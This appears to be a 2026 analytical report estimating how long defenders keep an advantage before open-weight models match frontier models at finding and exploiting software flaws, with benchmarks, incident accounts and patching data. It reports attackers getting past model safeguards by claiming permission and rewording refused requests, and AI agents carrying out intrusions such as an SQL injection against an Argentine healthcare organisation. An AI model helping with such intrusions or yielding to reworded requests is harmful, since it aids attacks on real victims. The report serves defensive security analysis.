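| Starting point | One security fix, already identified | Everything public on release day |
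| Limit | 3 million tokens per trial | 48 hours per attempt |
| Goal | Run code in the engine | Read a file on a visitor's computer |
| Successes | 8 of 18 fixes | 6 of 6 releases |

GLM-5.3's perfect score does not mean that it is better than Mythos Preview, because Anthropic counted success for each fix and Epoch AI for each release, which may contain many fixes. If its successes were independent, a model that can exploit 44% of fixes, as Mythos Preview did, would have a 95% chance of exploiting at least one of five fixes. But GLM-5.3 had to attack a complete browser and choose its own starting point, so each success required more work.

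If GLM-5.3 has roughly reached Mythos Preview's level, the lag between their release dates is 4.7 months, the same as on ExploitBench. The two studies also happen to have been published 4.7 months apart, but that interval depends on when the researchers did their work.

The estimated lag depends on the level of ability being compared. Opus 4.6, announced on 5 February, could already turn one of the 18 Firefox fixes into an exploit. If GLM-5.3 was the first open-weight model that could do the same, the lag at this lower level was 204 days, or 6.7 months. An earlier open-weight model might have been able to do it, which would make the lag shorter. Kimi K3 is the most likely candidate among the models released in July, but it completed no exploits on ExploitBench, even when given the fixes.

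The Firefox evidence is therefore consistent with a lag of about five to seven months, which overlaps with the four to seven months AISI measured for cyber skills in general. No comparable estimate exists for Windows. Epoch AI has not tested whether open-weight models can use fixes in compiled software to develop exploits, though it expects the threat to grow. If open-weight models are much worse than frontier models at reading compiled code, the lag for closed-source products could be longer.

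### The methods behind recorded attacks

These experiments show what a model can do when given a published fix, but attackers may prefer easier methods. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November, is the most useful official account of what attackers do. The agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", which are programs that let AI agents run an attack. Developers had built these programs for authorised security testing. Attackers combined them with cheap open models or with access to closed models from illegal resellers.

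The agency said none of the weaknesses in these attacks was new. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes its view that the frameworks did not let typical attackers do anything they couldn't have done otherwise. The frameworks worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. Ten days earlier, in the weekly newsletter *CTO at NCSC Summary*, Whitehouse had similarly described the flaws as unsophisticated and well understood. Most already had fixes that the victims could have installed.

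The security company CrowdStrike found that an attacker had given a model the name of a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked it to find a way in, without saying how. After 90 minutes, the model, running as an agent, had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw, a mistake that lets outsiders insert commands into a website's database queries. Programmers have known about this type of mistake for decades, and exploiting it requires no memory corruption. Johnson quotes Eric Loui, an analyst at CrowdStrike, as saying that many attackers do well enough with older models such as DeepSeek's, because those models' safeguards are easy to overcome.

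Attackers have also used published fixes. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) says that in November Google reported on a framework that had exploited already patched flaws in real attacks with no human involvement. This is the clearest sign that criminals or spies are automating N-day attacks outside a laboratory. The victims in the known cases mostly seem to have been slow to update. An attack in the few days before a release, like Epoch AI's, would be more serious because the victim could have done nothing to prevent it.

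Attackers can also use stolen or exposed passwords instead of finding a new flaw. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer of 2026. In most cases they got in by basic means, including reusing exposed credentials, so even some of the most capable models did not need a sophisticated exploit when a password was available.

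#### How the evidence changed during 2026

Earlier accounts were more reassuring. In June, Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security said that many of the AI-generated exploits and malware that researchers had seen in real attacks were not very good. Hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how to get round GLM-5.2's safeguards, but Baker thought they lacked the skill to use AI on the scale they wanted, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. In mid-September, Sanabria saw no increase in the use of zero-days and suggested that opportunistic attackers had no incentive to develop them because flaws that were years old still gave them all the access they needed.

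In late September, Martin wrote that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC reported such a rise. By 1 December, some security companies had so much work that they were turning clients away, and they blamed AI. Kobie (2026) notes in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that others in the industry disagreed.

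The evidence linking the increase to GLM-5.3 is weak, although the model's weights came out in late August, just before the increase began. CrowdStrike saw attackers using older models, and the frameworks may have mattered more than any one model. Exploiting an old, well-known flaw also does not require GLM-5.3's skill at building browser exploits.

The timing allows a partial test of open-model researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that if Mythos Preview had been open-weight in April, cyber incidents would have increased without causing a disaster. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument but admits to being nervous about it; he is not a security specialist. The NCSC's account of familiar attacks in larger numbers is closer to the increase he described than to a sudden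 collapse of security. However, it covers only the first three months after GLM-5.3's release, and attackers may need longer to build tools around a new model.

### Zero-days built with AI

In May 2026, Google announced that it had found a criminal group with a zero-day exploit that it believed the group had developed with AI. This was the first such case Google had identified. The group planned to use the exploit in a large-scale attack, and Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says the discovery may have prevented the attack.

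The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for administering computers, and it let an attacker bypass two-factor authentication, the extra check that follows a password. HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* describes it as a logic flaw. The developers had built in a wrong assumption about whom to trust. Ordinary automated tools might have missed the flaw because it doesn't cause a crash.

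The case shows that criminals can use AI to find new flaws, not only to repeat known attacks. It shows much less about exploit development, because a login bypass needs none of the memory manipulation that a browser exploit requires, and much of the work is done once someone has noticed the faulty assumption. An attacker who bypassed the second check would also normally still need the victim's password.

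Google did not believe that the group had used Gemini, but it did not identify the model involved, according to Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026). The group could have used an open-weight model or a closed one whose safeguards it had evaded, so the exploit can't help measure how long open-weight models take to catch up with frontier models.

Investigators may be missing other cases. They cannot always tell whether a person or a model wrote an exploit, and a careful attacker with a zero-day may avoid detection for months. The frameworks that the NCSC describes are noisy and therefore easy to notice. Suppose that, of 100 attacks, 10 use new flaws quietly and 90 use old flaws noisily. If defenders notice 80% of the noisy attacks and 10% of the quiet ones, they will record 73 attacks, only one of which uses a new flaw, so new flaws would account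 for 10% of the attacks but just over 1% of the records.

### Criminals and states

Sanabria's reasoning applies best to opportunistic criminals, who usually don't care which organisation they break into. They can scan the internet for any machine with an old flaw and skip those that have been updated. Published fixes suit these attackers well because one exploit may work on thousands of machines whose owners are slow to update, and AI makes it easier to try them all.

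A state that wants one ministry's files has fewer alternatives than a criminal does. If the ministry patches promptly and protects its passwords, the state may need a zero-day, and it can afford specialists to find one. It also has more reason to stay hidden. The lack of a visible rise in zero-day attacks is therefore better evidence about criminals than about states.

Google's May report documented groups backed by China, North Korea and Russia using AI for vulnerability research, according to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*. An open-weight model is convenient for a state because it can run in private, but a state with its own experts can manage without one. Criminal groups without such experts should benefit more once open-weight models can write browser exploits.

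State groups and criminals also share tools. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that both are adopting frameworks with several AI agents to speed up intrusions. The FBI has said that both are adopting Artex for this purpose. Artex was the framework that the NCSC saw most often in November, and attackers reportedly used it against the European Commission in October. A state that can break in through an old flaw has good reason to do so, because it can then save its zero-days for better-protected targets.

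## Which stage limits attackers, and how long a defender head start lasts

Attackers who can get in through an old flaw or a stolen password don't have to wait for a model that can write browser exploits, but those who want to break into fully updated software may have to. How long defenders stay ahead therefore depends on which stage of the attack is the bottleneck, a word people use in three different ways.

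### Three meanings of "bottleneck"

The bottleneck can be the stage that becomes possible last, the stage that handles the fewest cases, or the stage most likely to fail. For an attack with four stages, the corresponding calculations are:

first possible date = max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄)

most attempts per week = min(r₁, r₂, r₃, r₄)

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Here T is the date when attackers can first do a stage, r is the number of cases they can handle there each week, and p is the chance that a case gets through. With these invented figures, each calculation points to a different stage:

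| Stage | Possible from | Cases per week | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 1 March | 500 | 90% |
| Triage | 1 April | **20** | 80% |
| Exploit development | **1 September** | 50 | 60% |
| Intrusion | 1 June | 40 | **30%** |

No complete attack is possible before 1 September, because exploit development is the last capability to become available. After that date, triage limits the number of attacks. Of the 20 cases triaged each week, 16 get through, about 10 become working exploits and about 3 end in a successful intrusion. Doubling triage capacity would raise the total to about 6 successful attacks a week, as would raising the success rate of intrusions from 30% to 60%. Doubling exploit development capacity would not increase that number.

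The arrival date determines when the defenders' head start ends, while throughput and the product of the success probabilities determine how much damage follows. People often confuse these quantities when they argue about AI and hacking. Cheng and colleagues were concerned about arrival, because they worried most about Claude Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits, which attackers did not yet have. Anthropic is describing throughput when it calls human review the rate-limiting step in reporting bugs. Lambert points out that an exploit is only one of several things that must go right for an attacker, which is an argument about the product of the probabilities.

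### The head-start formula

The defender head start is

H = max over required stages s of T_open(s, q) − D

where D is the date when defenders gain access to the closed model, and T_open(s, q) is the date when an open-weight model first reaches the level q that the attack demands at stage s. If the result is zero or negative, attackers could already do everything they needed and defenders had no head start.

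The limiting stage is the one that arrives last, which need not be the one with the longest lag. Suppose defenders gain access on 1 July to a closed model that can do all four stages:

| Stage | First closed model | First open-weight model | Stage lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 1 March | 1 May | 2 months |
| Triage | 1 January | 1 September | 8 months |
| Exploit development | 1 July | 1 December | 5 months |
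| Intrusion | 1 April | 1 October | 6 months |

Defenders' head start lasts five months, until open-weight models can develop exploits on 1 December. Triage has the longest lag, at eight months, but closed models could already do it in January, so open-weight models catch up by September. A defender who took the triage lag as the head start would overestimate it by three months.

Attackers may also have another way to complete a stage. If a human expert, a bought exploit or a public fix can do the work sooner, the earlier date replaces T_open:

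T(s) = min(T_open(s, q), T_other(s))

If a criminal marketplace starts selling a suitable exploit on 1 August, intrusion becomes the limiting stage and the head start shrinks to three months. If the attacker also hires someone who can run the intrusion, triage becomes the limiting stage and the head start shrinks to two months.

### Three attackers

**A novice with one open-weight model** needs that model to do all four stages. In the example, this attacker must wait until at least 1 December. The wait could be longer, because the formula allows a different model for each stage and a novice may not know how to combine them. If the first model that can write exploits is poor at triage, the novice must wait for one that is good at both.

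Many targets are much easier to breach. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a lone hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The security firm OALABS Research obtained the hacker's working files, which included a CV with a full name and location. The hacker's prompts were often vague, but Claude researched exposed services, looked for weaknesses, wrote exploit code and collected data, supplying much of the skill the hacker seemed to lack.

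Both models were closed, but their safeguards did little to stop the hacker. Across more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one policy violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The hacker claimed to have permission for the work and reworded any request that a model refused. Uren thinks Qwen 3.6, which people can run on their own computers, would now do the job equally well. That is a judgement rather than a test result, but if it is right, any head start defenders had against attacks like these was over by June 2026.

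**A skilled team using AI for volume** can already do every stage by hand, so the formula gives it no waiting time. AI changes how much the team can do. Suppose it finds 20 usable bugs a month, writes 2 exploits and has time for 10 intrusions. A model that found ten times as many bugs would not increase the number of attacks, because the team would still have only 2 exploits, but one that helped it write 8 exploits a month would raise the number of attacks from 2 to 8.

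Such a team can also benefit from a weaker model than a novice needs, since a person can take over when the model gets stuck. Saxe expects operators to supervise teams of hacking agents through the stages of an intrusion and check on them only occasionally. Defenders stay ahead of these attackers only until an open-weight model speeds up the attackers' slowest stage.

**An attacker who uses only N-days** can skip discovery and most of triage because of the published fix. If an exploit is also public, only the intrusion remains. In the invented example, defenders then have a three-month head start against an attacker who needs a model for the intrusion, and none against one who doesn't. Without a public exploit, the attacker must wait until 1 December, like the novice.

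### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 129 days later, and planned to publish the weights about two weeks after that, around day 143. The later date is better for the formula because Z.ai could still block attackers who used a hosted version. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists subscriptions and a paid interface at launch, so some attackers may have had hosted access from day 129.

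The evidence for each stage gives these dates:

| Stage | Level of ability | Open-weight model | Days after 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Recognising a plain memory error in the right function | Models that already existed | 0 |
| Triage | Roughly matching Opus 4.6 at judging whether a known flaw affects a project | DeepSeek V4-Pro | At most 17 |
| Intrusion | Completing AISI's 32-step attack once in ten attempts | Kimi K3 | 111 |
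| Exploit development | Roughly matching Mythos Preview on exploit tests | GLM-5.3 | About 143 |

At these levels, exploit development was the limiting stage, and the head start was about 143 days (4.7 months). But the levels differ in difficulty. The discovery row covers only easy recognition, so an attack that depended on finding subtle flaws unaided could have a later limiting date.

The head start also varied between defenders. Partners who had used Mythos Preview for three weeks before the announcement would have had about 164 days before GLM-5.3's weights were due. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that by 23 June OpenAI had made its own security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and less restrictive. A defender who first got a comparable model that day would have had 66 days.

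Counting a head start in calendar days overstates how long some defenders could use Anthropic's model. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* recounts how a US directive suspended access for non-US nationals and Anthropic withdrew the model from customers.

### Anthropic's forecast

In May, Cheng and colleagues forecast that models at the level of Mythos Preview would become widely available within 6 to 12 months, or between 22 November 2026 and 22 May 2027. That implied a head start of 229 to 410 days from the announcement of Mythos Preview. The actual head start was about 143 days, less than two-thirds of the lower estimate.

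By Anthropic's account, the change came sooner than it had predicted. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, and Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote on 29 September that models with similar capabilities had arrived. However, the forecast did not mention open-weight models, and one could argue that a single model does not make an ability "widely available".

The gain was hard to predict partly because Z.ai seems not to have planned it. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company trained the model to find flaws, but the model also more than doubled its predecessor's score at exploiting them, which the company had not intended.

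### Did exploit development set the limit?

The order in which abilities arrived supports this view. In July, Kimi K3 completed an entire simulated intrusion but could not run its own code through any of ExploitBench's 41 browser bugs. About a month later, GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits. The Spanish-language Donweb article *GLM-5.3* reports that the model did so in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. That difference could easily be due to chance.

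The order of the stages is less certain than these dates suggest, because it depends on how reliably a model must succeed to count as capable of intrusion. Kimi K3 completed AISI's range once in ten attempts, while the newer version of Mythos Preview did so six times. If attackers need the higher success rate, open-weight models may have reached intrusion later than exploit development, and the head start may have lasted beyond August. Pogorelec reports that GLM-5.3 failed most of Irregular's long scenarios, which also supports a later date for intrusion.

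But attackers can do without a model more easily in an intrusion than in exploit development. Many criminals know how to move through a company network or can buy access from a broker. Far fewer people can write a reliable exploit for a modern browser. The intrusion stage is therefore most likely to limit novices, who have neither the experience nor the contacts.

Saxe proposes instead that no single task holds most attackers back. Criminal groups also need ways to choose victims, run servers and collect payments, which a model that writes exploits does not provide. If exploit development had been limiting most attackers, sophisticated new exploits should have become more common after August. The NCSC instead described a rise in attacks on familiar weaknesses, which fits Saxe's account better.

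*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. Attackers may have been unable to exploit the others or had easier options, and some attacks may have gone unnoticed. Discovering a flaw with AI therefore seldom led to a known attack, but the figure doesn't show which stage limited attackers.

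The Addis Ababa hacker's models dated from late 2025 and were good enough for the companies the hacker attacked, so nothing in the formula was still limiting attacks on those companies when Mythos Preview appeared. Exploit development is a convincing limit for attackers without specialist skills who want to break into well-maintained browsers or operating systems. States with their own exploit writers did not have to wait for AI that could develop exploits, and opportunistic criminals did not need it.

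### The defenders' four steps

Defenders have their own sequence of finding a flaw, checking it, fixing it and getting the fix installed. Attackers wait for the latest of several dates, because developers can improve models at every stage at the same time. For any one bug, the defenders' times add up:

time to protection = t_find + t_triage + t_fix + t_deploy

Anthropic said in May that high- or critical-severity bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only bugs that already had patches, so it would leave out the slowest cases. Installing a patch can take much longer. According to an October headline in Infosecurity Magazine, Moody's found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch.

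If a fix takes 14 days to write and another 90 to reach most users, maintainers would have to receive the report by day 39, 16 May, to protect those users by day 143. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in open-source software, less than a third of the number it would report by November. Even if maintainers had fixed every bug within two weeks, most of the reports would have come too late for users to install the fixes before GLM-5.3's weights were due.

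#### Glasswing's patching record

Anthropic's dashboard shows how the work progressed between May and November. The May figures come from the dashboard's first version and the accompanying update, and the November figures come from the current version.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects involved | 281 | 680 |
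| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. If maintainers had patched at a steady pace, they would have fixed roughly 400 flaws by the time GLM-5.3's weights were due. At 23 a week, clearing the November backlog would take almost four years.

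The backlog overstates the danger somewhat. Many reports had arrived recently, and some that Anthropic had sent without an outside check were false alarms. Maintainers also seem to have fixed the worst flaws first. By 22 May they had patched 75 of the 530 flaws reported as high or critical severity (14%), compared with 22 of the other 1,066 (2%).

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low early total. The 90 days that the industry usually allows before publishing details had not yet passed, some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and the people who review and repair open-source code were already overloaded. Several had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed high- or critical-severity flaws.

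#### Why critics count 217 fixes

VulnCheck counts 217 fixed flaws, not 629, and says that Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes between 8 September and 2 November. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that VulnCheck counted entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The larger number better measures how many fixes exist. The ledger's slow growth may partly reflect slow record-keeping, so it doesn't prove that maintainers almost stopped fixing bugs that autumn.

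VulnCheck also observed that the ledger listed about 1,650 findings as duplicates in November, up from 2 in September. It argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix it first. If that explains the duplicates, other people are independently finding many of the same bugs, and attackers could find them too. Some of the duplicates may instead be repeated entries within Anthropic's list, which would weaken that conclusion. VulnCheck also sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial reason to question a competing source.

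In October, Anthropic tried to relieve the shortage of reviewers by launching a scanner that lets maintainers request a search and check the results themselves (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). This gives more work to the people who also have to write the fixes.

#### Faster fixes behind company walls

The dashboard covers only open-source software, so, as Cornelißen notes, it leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. The partners have made more than 10,000 findings, but there is no public total of how many they have fixed.

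The available examples suggest that organisations fix flaws much faster in their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers used an Anthropic tool running the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 700 a week. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies repairing their own code instead of waiting for volunteers. The rates of 700 and 23 a week cover different kinds of flaws and different numbers of people, but the gap is large enough to matter.

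Checking findings more carefully before reporting them may also help get more flaws fixed. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted bug search that has reported 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. His team checks every finding and supplies a reproducible demonstration. A group reporting 120 flaws can choose easier projects and follow up on each report, so the same fix rate would be hard to achieve with 5,000 flaws.

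A company with its own engineers and automatic updates might fix many serious flaws in 143 days, but that was not enough time for open-source maintainers to clear the reports they received. Their scarcest resource was people's time, which earlier access to a model does little to increase.

### Whether a head start remains

AISLE disputes that defenders needed Mythos Preview. Fort argues that defenders can fix each flaw without knowing which ones an attacker would combine or in what order, so they don't need a model that can write exploits. He does not claim that AISLE matches Mythos at writing them.

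If Fort is right, D should be earlier than 7 April for defenders who already had a good bug-finding system. AISLE says it found 20 of the 23 zero-days OpenSSL disclosed in three releases between September 2025 and April 2026. A defender who could find such flaws in September 2025 had almost a year before an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview at exploiting them. The head start against novices would then come more from the gap between the ability to find flaws and the ability to exploit them than from exclusive access to one model.

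These credits show that AISLE's system can find important flaws, but not that it would find as many as Mythos Preview with the same effort, because each company chose where to look and some findings remain private. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, also rejects the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The Firefox results support that claim, since Mozilla fixed more than ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as it had with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier, though it may also have searched harder.

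Schneier has a stronger case when he criticises Anthropic for withholding the details needed to judge its results. Anthropic has an interest in showing that restricted release worked, and AISLE has an interest in showing that customers don't need a restricted model. The evidence for a real head start is strongest for exploit development, where Mythos Preview performed far better in separate tests than the open-weight models available in April.

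AISI describes the lag as time to prepare. The 4.7-month gap between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 falls within its July estimate of 4 to 7 months, but one case is not enough to make that range reliable for planning.

Uren argued on 26 June that advances in open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Mythos moot, and that governments should concentrate on improving security. The Addis Ababa case supports this argument for everyday hacking. The argument was premature for exploits against well-defended software, because GLM-5.3's weights were not released until 63 days later. Uren also acknowledged that attackers could not simply ask an open-weight model to run a fully automated campaign. The advice to improve security depends less on the exact date, because two months would have been too short for government and industry to switch from slow to fast patching.

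Lambert asks how much the timing of the head start's end matters. In early October, after GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with little visible effect, he wrote that the world would have been more or less fine with an open-weight Mythos Preview in April. After the disclosures later that month, he wrote that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software.

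Events after August can't fully test this claim, because defenders had already had more than four months with Mythos Preview when GLM-5.3 arrived. Mozilla and others had used that time to fix hundreds of flaws. An open-weight release in April would have given attackers the same ability before any of that work was done. The quiet first month is evidence against an immediate disaster in September, but weaker evidence about what would have happened in April.

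Closed models have also improved, giving defenders a new head start at a higher level of capability. GLM-5.3 did not match Mythos 5 at exploit development. Even if Kimi K3.1 Pro matched it when its weights were released on 4 November, defenders with access to Mythos 5 from its announcement on 9 June had 148 days. They may be able to find and fix flaws that attackers with GLM-5.3 would miss. But those attackers can still use any older flaw that remains unpatched, including those in the 4,458 reports awaiting a fix in November.
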